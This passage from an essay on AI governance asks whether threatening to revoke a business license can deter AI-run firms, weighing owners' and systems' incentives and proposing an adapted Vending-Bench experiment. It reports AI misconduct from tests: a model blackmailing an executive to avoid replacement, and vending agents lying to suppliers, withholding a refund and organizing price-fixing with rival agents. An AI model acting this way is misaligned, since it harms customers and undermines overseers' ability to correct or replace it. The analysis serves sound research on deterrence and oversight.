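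Licensing AI systems makes good sense as a way of screening them, but the license is a weaker hostage than a doctor's, however good the software is. Revocation wipes out a doctor's investment in training, whereas a developer whose model loses a medical license can sell the same model to law firms. The license would also have to belong to the company, with the record of each version attached. If it belonged to version 3, the developer could apply again with version 4, which might fix the problem or only change the version number.

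A regulator would also hesitate to revoke the license of a system that serves half a million people, as Victoria hesitated with Crown, because all of them would have to look for another provider on the same day. Revoking one doctor's license sends perhaps 2,000 patients looking. Utah's return to full review by doctors would not work for half a million people either, unless somebody had kept enough doctors available.

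### Whom the threat would move in an AI-run firm

Suppose an AI system makes the everyday decisions for a whole business, such as what stock to buy, what prices to set and how to answer complaints. The business needs a license, and the regulator threatens to revoke it for cheating customers. Four parties might respond to the threat.

| Party | What it would lose | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
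| Owner | The franchise value of the firm | The choice of system, its instructions, its spending limits and the off switch |
| Developer | One customer's fees, unless the penalty covers every firm using its model | The training that shapes conduct in all those firms |
| Insurer | One policy, plus any claims it has to pay | The price and conditions of cover |
| AI system | Nothing, unless someone has given it a stake | Each decision |

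The owner has the most to lose and fairly good control. Like the owner of a bank, the owner does not see each decision, but one who fears losing the license can pay for a better model, audits, and a human to approve unusual deals. The threat of losing the license works only if the firm is worth something. If software makes a shop nearly free to open, competitors will drive its profits toward zero, and an owner with no other assets will lose little by walking away. Some firms may have no owner. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law on limited liability companies already allows software to run a company with no members.

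The threat to a single firm's license gives the developer only a weak incentive. If the firm loses its license, the developer loses perhaps $20,000 a year in fees, and not even that if the firm's rivals buy the same model and take over its customers. The incentive becomes strong if the regulator can bar a model from every licensed firm that uses it, since one flaw in training may cause the same offense in thousands of places. Such a ban would also hurt careful owners, as Dean Ball's shared penalty would hurt careful developers.

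Insurers respond to claims but hardly at all to license revocation. They are useful because they can refuse coverage. Doctor-owned insurers, for example, dropped doctors far more often than medical boards take serious action against them.

That leaves the system, which controls the conduct and has nothing to lose.

### What it would take to deter the system itself

A threat to the license could affect the system's own choices only if the system gave weight to the firm's future. That doesn't require feelings or self-interest, since the owner's instructions or training can give it this goal. But if the system reliably follows instructions, the owner can simply tell it to obey the law, and the threat only needs to deter the owner. If it doesn't, telling it that the license is valuable may not help much either. The interesting cases are in between, where a system pursues profit well but treats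 other instructions as advice.

The system would also have to expect to still be running when the penalty falls, and firms often replace their models, sometimes every few months. Suppose a license earns a firm $100,000 a year more than its next best business would, which makes the license worth $1 million to an owner with a discount rate of 10 percent. If the chance of detection is 0.3 and the chance of revocation after detection is 0.5, the owner's expected loss from a dishonest scheme is $150,000. Now suppose a system considers a scheme worth $20,000 on its first day, and counts only the premiums earned while it is running, without discounting. Even if revocation would come immediately, the expected loss would exceed the gain only if the system expected to run for more than 16 months.

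| Decision-maker | Expected loss if revocation is immediate | Expected loss if revocation takes six months | Takes the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, indefinitely | $150,000 | $143,000 | No |
| System replaced after 24 months | $30,000 | $22,500 | No |
| System replaced after 12 months | $15,000 | $7,500 | Yes |
| System replaced after 4 months | $5,000 | $0 | Yes |

The owner's horizon has not changed. Banking had the same split between patient owners and an impatient manager, but it is more extreme here because few bank managers leave after four months. The table is based on the assumption that the system cares about its own term. A system that cared about the firm's bank balance in ten years, whoever was running the firm by then, would behave like the owner. Nobody can tell which kind of system a given model is by reading its instructions.

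Finally, the system must be unable to resume as a copy under another registration. Unlike a dismissed manager, the model that ran the closed shop may be running 500 others that afternoon, and the owner can start it again in a new company with the old company's notes. This is easier than it was for truck owners who reopened under a relative's name, since they had to find a relative first.

Meeting these conditions on purpose may be unwise, because a system that cares a great deal about staying in place has a reason to hide its mistakes and resist replacement. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested something close to this. It gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email, where they could learn that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave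 few other options, so the rate does not predict ordinary behavior, but the result shows that threatening a system can produce misconduct instead of preventing it.

### How AI shopkeepers have behaved

The best evidence on AI-run firms comes from very small ones. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson described in a 2025 paper. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. The run ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten consecutive days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of about $2,200, against $844 for a single human player. But every model failed badly in some runs. In one, the agent wrongly decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. A penalty cannot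 guide the behavior of an agent that does not know whether it still has a business.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It still sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to nearly everyone who asked, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and once promised to deliver orders in person. It finished with less money than it started with.

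Later that year newer models, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did better and mostly stopped losing money. Their lapses now came from ignorance of the law. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law forbids trading onion futures. When told about shoplifting, the shopkeeper proposed hiring a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A threat of revocation would have helped only by making the system check the law first. An exam before licensing would address such lapses more directly.

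By February 2026 the dishonesty looked more deliberate. In a harder version of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to have the largest bank balance after one simulated year. It finished with about $8,000 on average, then a record. It promised a customer a refund for an expired candy bar but never paid, reasoning that every dollar counted, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. When other AI agents ran competing machines, it organized them to fix prices.

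This evidence is limited. The instructions invited ruthlessness, and the model seems to have realized that it was in a simulation. The simulated year also ended on a known date, after which a good reputation was worth nothing, and there was no regulator. Klein and Leffler would have predicted cheating from anyone in that position. Much stronger models have since replaced this one. But the pattern suggests that deterrence becomes more relevant as the systems improve, because a system that cheats by calculation can also take a penalty into account.

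### An experiment that would vary the threat

None of these tests changed the chance of losing a license, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Vending-Bench could be adapted fairly easily to test this. Each agent would need a license to sell, and a simulated inspector would look for unpaid refunds, expired food and price-fixing. Runs would end on a random day so that agents would not know which day was the last. Researchers would separately vary the premium, the chance of inspection, the delay before revocation, whether the agent expects a new model to replace it on day 120, and whether it can buy a new license for $50 after losing the old one.

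One group of agents would need to see the rules with no penalty attached, since reading the rules might by itself reduce cheating. Results in these simulations also vary widely from run to run, so five runs per condition, as in the first paper, would be too few.

If the license brings in $20 a day and the agent expects to operate for 200 more days, the license is worth $4,000 to it. The theory then predicts that the agent will pay a $3.50 refund if withholding it carries more than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being caught and shut down. An agent that still keeps the $3.50 when the chance is 1 in 10 is not taking the license's value into account. A companion experiment should threaten to revoke the licenses of human owners, who would choose the model and write its instructions, and measure whether their shops treat customers better. Based on the argument so far, I expect the owners to respond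 more reliably than the agents.

### Registering agents and naming someone responsible

Whoever the threat is meant for, a regulator has to know which system acted and for whom. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each running instance of an AI system carry an identifier, as each airplane does, along with information about the instance and others of its type. Someone dealing with the agent could look up its certificates or past incidents, and an investigator would know whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and another group of co-authors, adds ways to tie an agent's actions to a legal person, report incidents and undo harmful actions. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh note that corporations have to register and can be sued, and ask what comparable arrangements markets full of AI agents would need.

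Registration strengthens revocation mainly by keeping owners who lose a license from returning, as screening does in trucking. A register linking owners, firms and agents would help the regulator recognize an owner who reopens under a new name with the same system. It would also improve detection, since the regulator cannot follow up a complaint about an anonymous agent.

A register cannot make anyone careful if they have nothing to lose, and it cannot reach agents that never sign up. Open-weight models can run without an identifier, so how well a register works depends largely on whether banks, suppliers and marketplaces refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

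Requiring a responsible person or firm partly fills the gap, if that party has assets or a license of its own at stake and the power to stop the system. In trucking, owners easily found relatives to sign the form. The doctors named in Utah are real professionals, but the state has agreed not to penalize them for signing.

The number of AI systems each person answers for matters too. Suppose each AI-run firm has a 1 percent chance of a serious offense in a year, careful supervision would cut that to 0.5 percent, and the responsible person loses their license after any offense. Someone who answers for 20 firms can cut their yearly chance of losing the license from 18 percent to under 10 by supervising carefully. Someone who answers for 1,000 will almost certainly lose it either way, so they have little reason to supervise any of them.
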